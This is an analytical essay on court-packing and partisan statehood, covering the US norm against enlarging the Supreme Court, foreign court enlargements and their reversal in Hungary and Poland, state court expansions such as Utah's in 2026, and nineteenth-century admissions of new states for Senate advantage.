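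By the late twentieth century almost no prominent politician would propose adding justices to change the Court's rulings. The law allowed it, so the restraint was a convention. Scholars disagree about whether that convention existed before Roosevelt's defeat.

Tara Leigh Grove, a legal scholar, argues that the norm against court packing took hold only in the 1950s. According to Braver, she thinks such a norm exists when both parties agree that something is off limits, so that a politician who proposes it can expect condemnation from allies as well as opponents. She finds no such agreement in the nineteenth century, when Congress changed the Court's size partly for partisan reasons. In her view, packing was then an acceptable way to deal with a Court that resisted the elected branches.

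Curtis Bradley and Neil Siegel similarly read the early changes as evidence that Congress had wide authority to alter the Court's size for ideological reasons. Braver counts them among the scholars who treat 1937 as the turning point. Bradley and Siegel distinguish what the Constitution forbids from what offends its spirit, and they call a breach of a convention like the one against court-packing "anticonstitutional".

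Braver thinks both accounts start from a mistaken history. If most changes served the circuits, Roosevelt was not reviving an accepted practice. Politicians had also rejected packing long before him. In 1802 the Speaker of the House suggested adding two or three justices, but no one in his party defended the idea. Party members warned in the same debates that each new government might enlarge the Court to get its way. In 1861 a Republican senator made much the same objection to the proposal to abolish the Court and replace it.

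Braver's evidence shows that politicians disliked court-packing well before 1937 and weakens the claim that they regularly practised it. But it does not show that they all thought it forbidden. Roosevelt found the idea distasteful and proposed it anyway. Eight of the eighteen committee members voted for his bill, and Robinson claimed majority support in the Senate for the substitute. If a firm convention had existed, we would expect far more of Roosevelt's own party to have refused to help him break it. Braver concedes that Grove's view could still be right even if no one had packed the Court before, because her test concerns what politicians would have condemned.

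The Senate committee's report also supports both views. In it, the committee accused Roosevelt of breaking with all precedent, but also urged Congress to "set a salutary precedent that will never be violated". The committee seems to have been trying to turn an older reluctance into a rule. Politicians in both parties then had to follow that rule for some years before anyone could call it a convention, which fits Grove's date fairly well. In 1954 the Senate passed a constitutional amendment to fix the Court at nine justices, but the House did not.

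The end of circuit-riding may also have helped. In 1891 Congress created separate judges for the circuit courts, so a party could no longer claim that new states needed another Supreme Court justice. After that, a proposal to add justices was much more likely to look like packing.

### Proposals since 2021

The convention was already weakening before the 2020 election. Eight candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination declined to rule out enlarging the Court. Many Democrats believed Republicans had gained their majority unfairly, and some scholars argued that adding justices would restore the balance. One candidate, Pete Buttigieg, proposed a fifteen-member Court with five Democratic appointees, five Republican appointees and five other members. Braver says this plan would not be packing if it really was neutral between the parties, because its purpose would not be to change the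 Court's ideological majority.

In 2021 President Joe Biden set up a commission to study reform of the Court. A draft of its opening chapter, published by the White House (2021), traced disputes about the Court's role back to the founding era. In its final report that December, the commission presented the case for and against expansion but took no position.

As SCOTUSblog summarises the debate, supporters of expansion argue that Congress has clear legal power to change the Court's size and has used it before, while opponents say that packing would break a long-standing norm and make the judiciary more political. The legal power does not show that expansion is wise, and the precedents are weak because most of the early changes had a practical purpose that no longer exists. The opponents' appeal to the norm is also weaker if, as many Democrats believe, Republicans broke other norms to win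 their majority. The more serious objection is that the next government could add justices of its own. Defenders of expansion reply that this did not happen after the nineteenth-century changes, but those changes seldom threatened the other party in the same way.

In April 2021 a group of Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to expand the Supreme Court from nine justices to thirteen. Republican presidents had appointed six of the nine, so at least four new seats were needed before Democratic appointees could hold a majority, which would be 7 to 6. The bill's sponsors noted that the country now had thirteen federal circuits, although justices had long ago stopped travelling to hear cases in them. Republicans have proposed constitutional amendments to fix the number of justices at nine.

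Neither idea has become law, and in 2026 the Court still has the nine seats that Congress set in 1869. An ordinary law fixing the number would offer little protection, because any majority able to pass a packing bill could repeal the limit in the same bill. A constitutional amendment would bind later majorities in Congress, but it would also protect the Court's current majority from dilution, as the cap proposed in 1719 would have protected the Whigs in the Lords. The Court's majority would be less secure than the Whigs, because justices' heirs do not inherit their seats and whoever controls the presidency and the Senate at the time fills each vacancy.

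## Constitutional courts packed since 1990

Roosevelt failed to enlarge the Supreme Court, but several presidents and prime ministers in other countries have since enlarged theirs. Kosař and Šipulová find that enlargement is the most common way to pack a court, ahead of emptying it or swapping its judges. They think it may appeal to governments because it seems compatible with the rule of law.

### Enlarging, emptying and swapping

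A government can partly empty a court by skipping a step in the appointment process. Between 2003 and 2005, the Czech president Václav Klaus severely restricted the work of his country's Constitutional Court by refusing to nominate new judges. Kosař and Šipulová concede that calling this packing is controversial. The head of a court can also stop a judge from working without removing him from office. In 2017 the pro-government head of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal sent her deputy, an opponent, on forced leave for the last months of his term.

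Replacing an opponent with a supporter shifts the margin by two votes. Governments often do this by lowering the retirement age. Hungary lowered it for ordinary judges from 70 to 62 in 2012, which freed 274 posts. The European Union's Court of Justice found that this broke EU law, but the judges had already left. When Poland tried something similar, the same court suspended the law early enough for the president of the Polish Supreme Court to return to her post.

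A retirement age can be introduced without removing sitting judges. Britain introduced one for judges in 1959 but applied it only to new appointments, so Lord Denning, the last judge with life tenure, stayed until 1982.

Four of the best-known enlargements since 1990 took different legal routes.

| Country | Seats | Legal route | Majority required | Who chose the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1990 | 5 to 9 | Ordinary law | Simple majority in both houses | The president, with the Senate's consent |
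| Venezuela, 2004 | 20 to 32 | Organic law | Disputed (simple or two-thirds) | The National Assembly |
| Turkey, 2010 | 11 to 17 | Constitutional amendment | Three-fifths of parliament, then a referendum | The president (14 seats) and parliament (3 seats) |
| Hungary, 2011 | 11 to 15 | Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of parliament | Parliament, by two-thirds |

Kosař and Šipulová list the Turkish and Hungarian cases under 2012, but Turkish voters approved the enlargement of their court in September 2010, and Hungary's new judges took office in 2011.

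### Argentina and Venezuela

Carlos Menem became president of Argentina in 1989, during hyperinflation, and planned to sell state companies and govern partly by decree. He reportedly asked, "why should I be the only President who won't appoint his own Supreme Court?" The constitution let Congress set the number of judges, so he needed only an ordinary law to add more, which Congress passed in April 1990. Its supporters said the court had too much work.

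Four new judges were too few to outvote the five already there, but two of the five resigned at about this time, one in protest, so Menem filled six of the nine seats. The court ruled for him so often that Argentines spoke of an "automatic majority". It took a dispute over the sale of the national airline away from a lower court, allowing the sale to go ahead. Then, in December 1990, it upheld a decree that had converted people's bank deposits into long-term government bonds.

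Menem's appointees were less useful to later governments. In February 2002, two years after he left office, the court ruled against a freeze on bank withdrawals that the new Peronist president was trying to maintain. Menem's appointees still held a majority, but Congress was considering impeaching them, and the freeze was extremely unpopular. The judges may have been protecting themselves, or they may have thought the freeze unlawful.

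Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, had a more immediate quarrel with the country's Supreme Tribunal. In August 2002 it voted 11 to 8 to dismiss charges against four officers over the coup that had briefly removed him that April. In 2004 its electoral chamber sided with opponents who were collecting signatures for a vote to recall him.

Chávez's supporters in the National Assembly passed a law in May 2004 that raised the number of judges on the tribunal from 20 to 32. The constitution required a two-thirds vote before the Assembly could take up most organic laws, a special class of statute that includes laws on major state institutions. Chávez's side had only a narrow majority and argued that the rule did not cover this law. The tribunal's constitutional chamber, which tended to favour the government, agreed. Supporters again gave the caseload as their reason for adding judges.

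The law added two judges to each of the six chambers in which the tribunal mostly works. The constitutional chamber grew from five to seven judges, and the other five chambers grew from three to five. If a three-member chamber had been voting 2 to 1 against the government, two new judges who sided with the government would make it 3 to 2 in favour. Kosař and Šipulová report that this gave Chávez a majority in every chamber, including the electoral one.

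The law also let the Assembly appoint judges by a simple majority if it failed to reach two-thirds in three attempts. In December 2004 the Assembly chose 17 judges at once, 12 for the new seats and 5 for vacancies, and these appointees made up a majority of the enlarged tribunal.

In 2014, the Venezuelan lawyer Antonio Canova and three colleagues published the best-known evidence of how the tribunal behaved after the packing. They reviewed more than 45,000 judgments that three of its chambers had issued over roughly nine years, and reported that the tribunal had never ruled against the government on a matter important to the government.

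That result is striking even if a few cases are disputable, but the large count makes it look more precise than it is. Most judgments of a high court are routine, so far fewer than 45,000 tested the judges' independence. People who expect to lose also stop bringing cases, so some of the most revealing ones are missing from the count. And because the count begins after the enlargement, it cannot be used to measure how much the new seats changed. The government had other ways to influence judges, including removing them. The Assembly had already tried to annul the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who wrote the 2002 ruling on the officers.

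### Turkey and Hungary

In 2008 six of the eleven judges on Turkey's Constitutional Court voted to dissolve the governing party, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's AKP, for undermining the secular state, one vote short of the seven required. The same year the court struck down a constitutional amendment meant to let women wear headscarves at universities.

In 2010 the government proposed to enlarge the court to seventeen as part of a package of constitutional amendments. Parliament passed the package with 336 of its 550 votes, too few to avoid a referendum. About 58% of voters approved it. They had to accept or reject the package as a whole, so the result is weak evidence of what they thought about the court.

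The government had a reasonable practical case for enlarging the court, because the amendments let individuals complain directly to it about violations of their rights, which would bring thousands of new cases. The old court also reviewed the package before the referendum and struck out only some of the wording, although one might have expected its judges to resist a plan that diluted their votes.

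The enlargement changed the court less abruptly than six new seats might suggest, because four went to its existing substitute members and parliament chose judges for the other two. The president, who had previously appointed every member, now filled fourteen of the seventeen seats, mostly from lists drawn up by other courts and public bodies. Abdullah Gül, a founder of the AKP, was president until 2014 and filled further vacancies. The package also protected the AKP, whoever sat on the court, by raising the vote needed to dissolve a party to two-thirds, or twelve of the seventeen judges.

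The enlarged court sometimes ruled against the government. In April 2014 it ordered the government to lift a ban on Twitter, and in 2016 it ruled that the detention of two journalists had violated their rights. Erdoğan said he respected neither decision. But after a failed coup in July 2016, the court dismissed two of its own members and then declined to review the government's emergency decrees, abandoning a precedent. Fear probably explains this change better than the 2010 enlargement does. A later amendment cut the court to fifteen members by removing the seats reserved for military judges.

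Hungary's government changed the rules for choosing constitutional judges before it added any seats to the court. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its allies won 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, just over the two-thirds needed to elect a judge. But a committee with one member from each party first had to nominate the candidates, which gave even small parties a say. In July, Fidesz amended the constitution so that the committee's membership reflected each party's share of seats in parliament. Fidesz could then nominate and elect judges without anyone else's agreement.

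Parliament enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen in 2011 and elected five that summer, for the four new seats and one vacancy. Fidesz alone had now chosen seven of the fifteen judges, including two elected in 2010, and its choices became a majority in early 2013 as older judges left. The government could again point to a growing caseload, because a new constitution widened the right to bring complaints. But the new seats would have been much less useful to Fidesz under the old nomination rule, because other parties would have had a share in filling them.

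In July 2012 the court struck down the lower retirement age for ordinary judges, before the EU court did. In January 2013 it rejected a plan to make voters register before elections. Three Hungarian civil-liberties organisations later examined 23 politically important cases from 2011 to 2014. They found that the court mostly ruled against the government's interests before Fidesz's judges became a majority, and mostly in their favour afterwards.

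This count is far smaller than the Venezuelan one but is better evidence about packing, because it compares the court before and after the change. However, the organisations, which often opposed the government, chose which cases were important and decided what the government wanted in each. The cases also differed between the two periods. And a government with two-thirds of parliament could overrule the court by amending the constitution, as Fidesz did several times, which may have discouraged even independent judges from ruling against it.

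### Poland in 2015

Poland's government gained control of the Constitutional Tribunal without adding to its fifteen seats. In October 2015, shortly before a general election, the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elected five judges. Three were to replace judges whose terms would end before the new Sejm met. The other two seats would not become vacant until December, so the outgoing majority had no right to fill them.

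The Law and Justice party (PiS) then won the election. President Andrzej Duda, its ally, refused to swear in any of the five judges the old Sejm had elected. The new Sejm elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore them in. The Tribunal ruled on 3 December that the old Sejm had validly elected three of its judges but not the other two, so PiS had been entitled to fill only two of the five seats it took. Poles called the judges in the three disputed seats "dublerzy", or stand-ins.

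The European Court of Human Rights considered one of these appointments in *Xero Flor w Polsce sp. z o.o. v. Poland* (2021). Wild animals had ruined some of a company's turf, and Polish courts awarded it only part of the compensation it wanted. The company complained to the Constitutional Tribunal, where a panel that included one of the stand-ins ended the case in 2017. The European Court held unanimously that the stand-in's participation had violated the company's right to a "tribunal established by law".

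The European Court of Human Rights asked whether there had been a clear breach of domestic law, whether the breach concerned a fundamental rule for appointing judges, and whether the country's own courts had reviewed it effectively and offered a remedy. The court found against Poland on all three questions. In November 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal responded by ruling that the article of the European Convention on Human Rights behind the judgment was partly incompatible with the Polish constitution.

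The test would probably not catch a lawful enlargement. Hungary's parliament validly amended the constitution before it elected the new judges, so their election broke no domestic rule. Poland's stand-ins were easier to challenge because three other people had a better legal claim to the same seats. A government can avoid such a challenge by amending the constitution before it appoints its judges, but that usually requires a bigger majority than PiS had.

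### Undoing a packed court

Kosař and Šipulová accept that a new government may sometimes change a court's membership in response to earlier packing, but only if it also does so legitimately, for example by keeping its response proportionate. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The Ius ad Bellum and Ius in Bello of Court-Packing*, the legal scholar Tom Daly treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, which depends on how well a change fits the principles of constitutional democracy and the rule of law. Both approaches allow a government to repair a packed court, but almost any government could claim to be doing that.

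After Néstor Kirchner became president in 2003, Argentina's Congress impeached several of the judges in Menem's majority. Two lost their seats and others resigned before they could be tried, so the majority had already gone when the court returned to five seats in 2006. Kosař and Šipulová list these removals as packing techniques, under abusive impeachment and forced resignation.

Kirchner accepted some limits on his power to fill the court with his own supporters. In 2003 he issued a decree that required the government to publish the names and records of its candidates and invite comments before nominating them. In 2006 Congress passed a law reducing the court from nine seats to five. Two seats were empty at the time, so the president gave up two appointments. The seven sitting judges could stay, and the court would shrink to five only as they died or retired, which took until the middle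 of the next decade.

In 2022 the Argentine Senate voted for a court of fifteen justices, but the lower house did not pass the bill.

Hungary's new government is removing judges more quickly. Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, defeated Orbán in April 2026 and won a two-thirds majority of its own. On 13 July parliament adopted a constitutional amendment that introduced an age limit of 70 for constitutional judges. It also barred anyone who had served more than twelve years in parliament, according to taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn*. The second rule removed Csaba Hende, a former Fidesz defence minister who had sat in parliament for about twenty years.

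Parliament replaced Hende within days, electing the law professor Pál Sonnevend with 138 of its 199 votes. At the start of September the court's president, Péter Polt, and three other judges lost their seats under the age limit. EFE's *El Parlamento de Hungría elige 5 nuevos miembros independientes* (2026) counts five removals by age, but HírTV's *Toroczkai László* (2026) reports four departures on that date and a fifth judge who would complete her term in November. On 15 September parliament elected five more judges, including Miklós Ligeti, a former legal director of Transparency International in Hungary.

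Magyar added no seats, but these swaps were still a form of packing under Kosař and Šipulová's definition. The six new judges do not yet control the court, since nine from the Fidesz years remain. EFE reports that five more judges will reach 70 by 2028, which would let Tisza gain a majority without changing the rules again.

Magyar argues that the old judges served Orbán instead of checking the government. Orbán calls the removals arbitrary rule, and Fidesz refused to nominate candidates or vote. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, Jaraczewski (2026) considers the changes perilous but necessary. If Hungary had followed the British example and applied the age limit only to new judges, some of Orbán's appointees could have stayed well into the 2030s. This makes some early change easier to defend, but it does not explain why one party had to choose all the replacements.

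Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) points out that the selection rules have not changed, so Tisza can now nominate and elect judges alone, just as Fidesz did, and that nobody doubts the candidates' suitability. But eight of the nine members of the committee that chose them voted to put forward only Tisza's candidates. ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika* reports that Amnesty International had already criticised Sonnevend's election because parliament rushed it and one party made the choice without professional or political consultation. Restoring the committee with one member from each party would have reduced Tisza's influence and given a future government less reason to repeat the process.

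Poland's government could not copy Hungary because it lacked the majority to amend the constitution and faced a hostile president. It also had to stay within international limits. TVN24's *Venice Commission issues opinion on Constitutional Tribunal* reported that the Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, had said that ending the terms of all the Tribunal's current judges would be unacceptable.

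In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Tribunal was not an independent and impartial court. According to XYZ's *ECJ ruling*, the reason was that three members and the former president, Julia Przyłębska, had been improperly appointed. During 2026 the Sejm elected eight judges to vacant seats, which is not packing. Eight is a majority of the Tribunal's fifteen seats, so it mattered a great deal whether the new judges could start work.

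President Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supports, accepted the oaths of only three. The other five took their oaths in parliament without him, and the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, would not let them hear cases. In May the European Court of Human Rights told the Tribunal to accept the four the president had refused by then. The Tribunal replied that the European court had no authority over the matter, according to Notes from Poland (2026), and then endorsed the president's position.

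Duda had done the same in 2015. By refusing an oath, a president can keep an elected judge off a court without having any power to choose judges. In October 2026 the Venice Commission said that Nawrocki had to accept the oaths urgently, and that if he refused, the judges could take them without him as long as they followed the legal form and delivered the oath to him. UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki* reported this opinion alongside the swearing-in of Berek, a former government minister. His election was lawful in the Commission's view, but choosing a former minister did not support the government's claim that it wanted to take politics out of the Tribunal.

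On 30 October the new judges entered the Tribunal's building amid protests. Jaraczewski (2026), in *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, reports that one of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for 30 days. She relied on a rule that gives temporary leadership to the judge with the most judicial experience. But she was one of the five whose oaths Nawrocki had refused, so her authority depended on the point in dispute.

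The Tribunal's official account called the change in leadership a coup. Several former presidents of the Tribunal supported the change, but the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw doubted its legal basis, according to iDNES.cz's *Bývalí předsedové polského ústavního soudu podpořili změny ve vedení. Naopak kritizovali Nawrockého* (2026). Eight judges then decided that they were enough to pass resolutions for the whole Tribunal. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Spór o kworum w TK ma swoją historię* (2026), there were similar doubts about Przyłębska's selection in 2016, when only six judges voted. On 26 November a disciplinary panel suspended Święczkowski, who regards all of this as usurpation, for another twelve months.

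On 4 December the new majority gave up some power by deciding to assign pending cases to judges in alphabetical order, with exceptions only for stated reasons, according to RMF24's *Rewolucja w Trybunale Konstytucyjnym. Sędziowie zdecydowali o nowych zasadach*. This makes it harder for whoever leads the Tribunal to choose a panel that will reach a particular result. The change does not settle who lawfully leads the Tribunal, and a later PiS government could treat these judges' rulings as invalid, just as the present government has refused to publish Tribunal rulings since 2024.

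Poland faces the same problem on a larger scale in its ordinary courts, where it must decide what to do about judges appointed or promoted between 2018 and 2025. The Venice Commission issued an opinion on a draft law about these judges in February 2026. Replacing many judges at once would disrupt the courts, while keeping them all would reward the previous government for breaking the rules.

### American state courts

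American states have enlarged their supreme courts with much less disruption. Arizona went from five justices to seven in 2016, and Georgia from seven to nine. Each change needed only an ordinary law, and a Republican governor filled the new seats in both states.

Supporters of the expansion in Arizona said that a growing state should have a larger court with a wider range of views. Chief Justice Scott Bales replied that the court's caseload did not require more members. Republican governors had already appointed four of the five justices, so the two new seats strengthened an existing majority. Kosař and Šipulová would still count that as packing if the change was irregular.

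Supporters of Georgia's expansion also cited population growth and said that the court had not grown since the 1940s. But the same law moved several kinds of appeal, including disputes over land and wills, to a lower court. This weakened the argument that the justices had too much work, although supporters could answer that the court would have more time for its hardest cases. Georgia's constitution allows no more than nine justices, a limit the court has now reached.

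Utah's enlargement in 2026 was more contentious. The legislature had lost a series of cases before the state supreme court. The ACLU of Utah's *SB134 (Court Amendments)* (2026) lists rulings on electoral districts, abortion and public unions. Republican lawmakers then raised the number of justices from five to seven. The House passed the bill 57 to 18, according to Deseret News (2026), and Governor Spencer Cox signed it the next day, 31 January. Utah's governor appoints justices with the consent of the state senate, which Republicans also controlled.

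Cox and Republican leaders denied that they were packing the court. They said that states of similar size had seven justices and that the courts needed more resources, according to Kiowa County Press' *Utah Legislature passes bill to expand Utah Supreme Court*. The bill also added judges to lower courts, which fits that explanation. But the judiciary had not asked for more justices (Associated Press, 2026), and some legal experts thought a larger court might work more slowly. The Utah House Democrats (2026) said the court had no meaningful backlog, and the state bar also opposed the change.

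The timing is the strongest evidence against the official explanation. The legislature was preparing to appeal a ruling that gave Democrats a good chance of winning one of Utah's four House seats, and the new justices could have been in place to hear the appeal. Two votes might not have been enough, though. The court had ruled unanimously against the legislature at an earlier stage of the dispute in 2024, and two new justices siding with the legislature would have made that 5 to 2. But if the original five justices split 3 to 2 against the legislature in another case, two new votes could turn that into a 4 to 3 win.

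Utah's constitution says that a change in the number of justices must not remove anyone from office. This prevents a sudden cut in the court's size but not an enlargement. Because more than two-thirds of each chamber supported the bill, Cox could start adding justices at once. If the majority had been smaller, the state's rule on when laws take effect would have made him wait several months, possibly until after the court had decided the appeal.

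## New American states admitted for partisan advantage

The United States Congress can add two senators by passing an ordinary law to admit a new state, just as Utah's legislature added two justices to its supreme court. This takes a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, as the Institute for Justice's *The Article IV, Section III Controversy* explains. Every state has two senators, whatever its population. The Constitution also forbids any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so the new seats are permanent, unlike the extra seats in Canada's Senate.

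McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal (1999), in *Congress and the Territorial Expansion of the United States*, compare admitting a state to taking a new partner into a firm, who may make the firm richer but dilutes every existing partner's share. They studied congressional votes on statehood up to 1912 and concluded that the short-run effect on the political balance mattered most. That effect was much larger in the Senate than in the House, because most new states had few people. The six states that joined in 1889 and 1890 added twelve senators to a chamber of 76, but fewer than ten members to a House of more than 300.

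By custom, a territory needed enough people to fill an average House district before it could become a state. Stephen Douglas, an Illinois senator, called this "a sound rule of universal application" in a speech quoted in *Stacking the Senate, Changing the Nation* (Stewart and Weingast, 1992). But according to a Congressional Research Service report (1985), neither the Constitution nor any other law required Congress to apply the usual tests for statehood.

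### Slave states and free states

Before the Civil War, the main question about a new state was whether it would allow slavery. The slave states never had a majority in the House, so they relied on the Senate to protect slavery.

When Alabama joined in December 1819, there were eleven slave states and eleven free ones. Missouri had already applied, and about one in six of its people were enslaved. In February 1819 the House had voted 82 to 78 to free enslaved children born there once they reached 25, but the Senate refused. Congress eventually resolved the dispute by admitting Maine, which had been part of Massachusetts, as a free state in 1820 and Missouri as a slave state in 1821. The deal also barred slavery north of latitude 36°30′ in the rest of the Louisiana Purchase, the land the United States had bought from France in 1803.

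Congress then admitted states roughly in pairs. Arkansas and Michigan joined within a year of each other, and a single bill covered Florida and Iowa. By 1848 there were fifteen slave states and fifteen free states. While admissions stayed paired, neither side gained votes over the other. McCarty and colleagues find that senators divided by party over Arkansas and Michigan, with no sign of a split between North and South, although the same Congress divided by region on other questions about slavery.

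California broke the balance in 1850 by joining as a free state with no slave state to match it. Weingast argued that admitting states in pairs had been a commitment by the North to preserve the South's veto, and that breaking that commitment helped bring on the Civil War. McCarty and colleagues doubt that there was ever such a commitment. The Missouri deal had left most of the unsettled land to the North, so the free states were bound to pull ahead once people moved there. The South also did not need half the states to stop a constitutional amendment against slavery, since just over a quarter could block one. On this view, the balance lasted mainly because the North's share of the land filled up slowly. Minnesota and Oregon joined as free states in 1858 and 1859 without much resistance from the South, which fits this view.

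Southern politicians also tried to gain senators by dividing the same land into more states. Southern Democrats proposed letting Florida split into two states later, but the House rejected the idea by 121 votes to 75. In June 1844 the Senate rejected a treaty to annex Texas by 35 votes to 16, far short of the two-thirds in favour that a treaty needed. Supporters then switched to a resolution that needed only a simple majority in each house, and the Senate passed it by 27 to 25 the following February. Its terms allowed Texas to divide into as many as five states.

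Texas never split into smaller states. In 1849 Daniel Webster, a northern senator looking for a compromise, considered a plan to make three slave states out of it, but many Texans opposed the division. Some feared that the thinly settled southwest, which had few slaves, would become a free state on their border. Because a state had to consent to its own division, their opposition helped prevent the addition of four senators.

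### West Virginia, Nevada and Colorado

Eleven southern states left the Union in 1860 and 1861, which gave the Republicans large majorities in Congress. The Republicans expected to lose those majorities once the South returned, and they began admitting new states that would probably vote Republican.

To admit West Virginia, Congress needed the consent of Virginia's legislature, which had joined the Confederacy. Unionists from the western counties met at Wheeling and declared themselves the lawful government of Virginia. Lincoln recognised them, and the Senate seated the two senators they chose. The Unionists then passed a law giving Virginia's consent for the western counties to leave. ThinkProgress' *The forgotten history of how Abraham Lincoln helped rig the Senate* recounts these events and urges Democrats to use statehood the same way.

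This consent met the wording of the Constitution, but it was weak because the people who gave it came mostly from the counties that wanted to leave. The new state had a strong claim apart from its votes. It had about 296,000 people, more than twice the number needed for a House seat, and many of them had refused to follow Virginia out of the Union. Senate Republicans voted 21 to 7 to admit it. Charles Sumner, a leading abolitionist, voted no because its constitution did not end slavery at once. West Virginia entered the Union in June 1863.

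Nevada's claim was much weaker. The 1860 census had found 6,857 people there, and a House seat required 127,381. Stewart and Weingast estimate that Nevada had 21,111 people when it became a state in 1864, about 17% of the requirement. A different method gives 26,254. In 1863 Benjamin Wade, a Republican senator from Ohio, had told the Senate that Nevada already had at least 45,000 people. He predicted that it would have more than 150,000 within a year, but it did not reach 150,000 until 1950.

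Republicans may also have admitted Nevada to discourage it and California from leaving the Union. That might explain the hurry, but it does not give Nevada's settlers a better claim to statehood than those of other territories. James Bryce, a British writer on American politics, later called Nevada "a rotten borough", like the parliamentary seats that Britain abolished in 1832.

Colorado had a bigger immediate effect. President Andrew Johnson, who was quarrelling with the Republicans in Congress, had vetoed bills to admit it in 1866 and 1867. Republicans passed another on 3 March 1875, the day before a new Democratic majority took over the House. Congress usually had to approve a new state's constitution, but this law let the president admit Colorado by proclamation, so the Democratic House would not get a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, a proclamation is one of two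 ways to complete an admission.

Colorado joined the Union in August 1876, and its legislature chose three presidential electors that autumn. They voted for the Republican, Rutherford Hayes, who won by 185 electoral votes to 184. Without Colorado he would have lost by two, although the disputed returns from several other states mattered just as much. The House responded in December by voting to investigate whether Colorado was really a state.

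Whether Colorado had enough people depends on which figure one uses. It had slightly fewer than 40,000 in 1870, according to a history essay on Bunk, while New Mexico had more than 90,000. On the last day of the session, the House voted on both territories under a rule requiring a two-thirds majority. Colorado passed by 166 to 78 and New Mexico failed by 155 to 86. Nativist objections to New Mexico's Spanish-speaking majority probably explain the different outcomes. Stewart and Weingast's method puts Colorado at about 132,500 by 1876, close to an average district. That estimate relies on the 1880 census, so Congress could only guess at the population in 1875, though its guess was fairly accurate.

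### The six states of 1889 and 1890

For most of the 1880s neither party controlled the whole government, so neither could admit the territories it wanted. Bills to admit the Dakota Territory, which was Republican, passed one house but not the other. Then in November 1888 the Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

The Democrats held the House and the presidency until March, and they used the time to bargain. They expected the next Congress to admit Dakota and Washington anyway, so they agreed to both in exchange for Montana, which they thought would vote Democratic. They also asked for New Mexico, but Republicans refused. In February 1889 the House accepted the main terms by 148 to 102, with seventeen Democrats joining the Republicans. The law split Dakota into two states, and President Grover Cleveland signed it (Fascinating Politics, *The Six State Admission Spree*,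 2025). A veto would have gained him almost nothing, since his successor was about to take office.

In 1890 the Republicans admitted Wyoming and Idaho without Democratic help. The House approved Wyoming by 139 to 127, and no Democrat voted for it. On the final vote for Idaho, all but two Democrats left the floor, hoping that too few members would remain for a valid vote.

| State | Joined | Estimated population | Share of an average House district |
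|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 1864 | 21,111 | 17% |
| Nebraska | 1867 | 94,747 | 74% |
| Colorado | 1876 | 132,542 | 97% |
| North Dakota | 1889 | 175,576 | 114% |
| South Dakota | 1889 | 323,567 | 210% |
| Montana | 1889 | 132,548 | 86% |
| Washington | 1889 | 329,020 | 213% |
| Idaho | 1890 | 88,548 | 57% |
| Wyoming | 1890 | 62,555 | 41% |

The populations come from the table that McCarty and colleagues took from Stewart and Weingast. For the last six states, the average district size is about 154,000 people, which is the 1880 US population divided by the 325 House seats.

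Both halves of Dakota were large enough to qualify as states, and many Dakotans wanted the division. But Republicans were less generous to territories that might elect Democrats. Utah had more than 200,000 people in 1890 but remained a territory until 1896. Republicans had a real objection to Mormon polygamy, though Stewart and Weingast note that it troubled them much more than it troubled Democrats. New Mexico, which also had more people than Idaho and Wyoming combined, waited until 1912.

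One supporter of the admissions wrote in *Frank Leslie's*, a popular magazine, that the parties differed "as the difference between the light and darkness, day and night". The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money quotes this as part of an argument that Republicans had to stay in power. The new states' first twelve senators were all Republicans. Montana's two rival legislatures had each elected a pair of senators, and the Senate's Republican majority seated the Republicans.

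### What if Congress had kept to the population rule?

To estimate how much the Republicans gained, Stewart and Weingast reconstructed Congress as it would have been under the old custom. The territories had no reliable census between the national ones, so Stewart and Weingast assumed steady growth from each census to the next. They calculated the average population of a House district for each decade and, in their alternative history, admitted each territory once its population reached that average.

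Some territories would have joined later than they did, and others sooner. South Dakota, Washington, Utah and Oklahoma passed the threshold some time before Congress admitted them, so Stewart and Weingast had to estimate how those states would have voted. They gave each missing House seat to the party of the territory's non-voting delegate, the territory's electoral votes to the party that won the delegate's election that year, and its senators to the party that controlled the territorial legislature. If the parties split the legislature, each got one senator. Oklahoma had no delegate for much of the period, so they treated it as Republican in every election except 1896.

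The estimate keeps the actual state borders, including the divisions of Virginia and Dakota, so it probably understates the Republicans' gain. Without those divisions, there would have been fewer Republican states.

Under this rule, Nevada would have become a state in 1970. Democrats would also have controlled more Senates in the 1880s and 1890s. Stewart and Weingast extended this alternative history to Supreme Court appointments, though they acknowledge that some Republican justices might have delayed retirement if a Democratic Senate were to vote on their successors.

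The Senate of 1887 to 1889 shows how much such results depend on which states are counted. Republicans held it by 39 seats to 37, while Democrats had the House and the presidency. ThinkProgress subtracts the four Republican senators from Nevada and Colorado and concludes that Democrats would have controlled both chambers and the presidency, and could have admitted new states on their own terms. But by Stewart and Weingast's own population estimates, Colorado would have qualified for statehood by 1877, and removing only Nevada leaves a tie at 37. The same population standard would by then have admitted South Dakota, Washington and Utah, whose senators' parties are the hardest to guess. The general finding that early admissions helped Republicans in the Senate is convincing, but which party would have won a particular vote is much less certain.

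### How long the new states stayed loyal

The Republicans lost the House in the elections of 1890, the year they admitted Wyoming and Idaho. By March 1893 they had lost the Senate and the presidency too, even with six extra states.

In 1896 the parties fought the presidential election largely over money. Many western farmers and miners wanted the government to coin more silver, which would have raised prices and made debts easier to pay. The Republican candidate, William McKinley, wanted a currency backed by gold. His Democratic opponent, William Jennings Bryan, supported silver and won eight of the nine states in the table above. McKinley won only North Dakota among them but still won the presidency.

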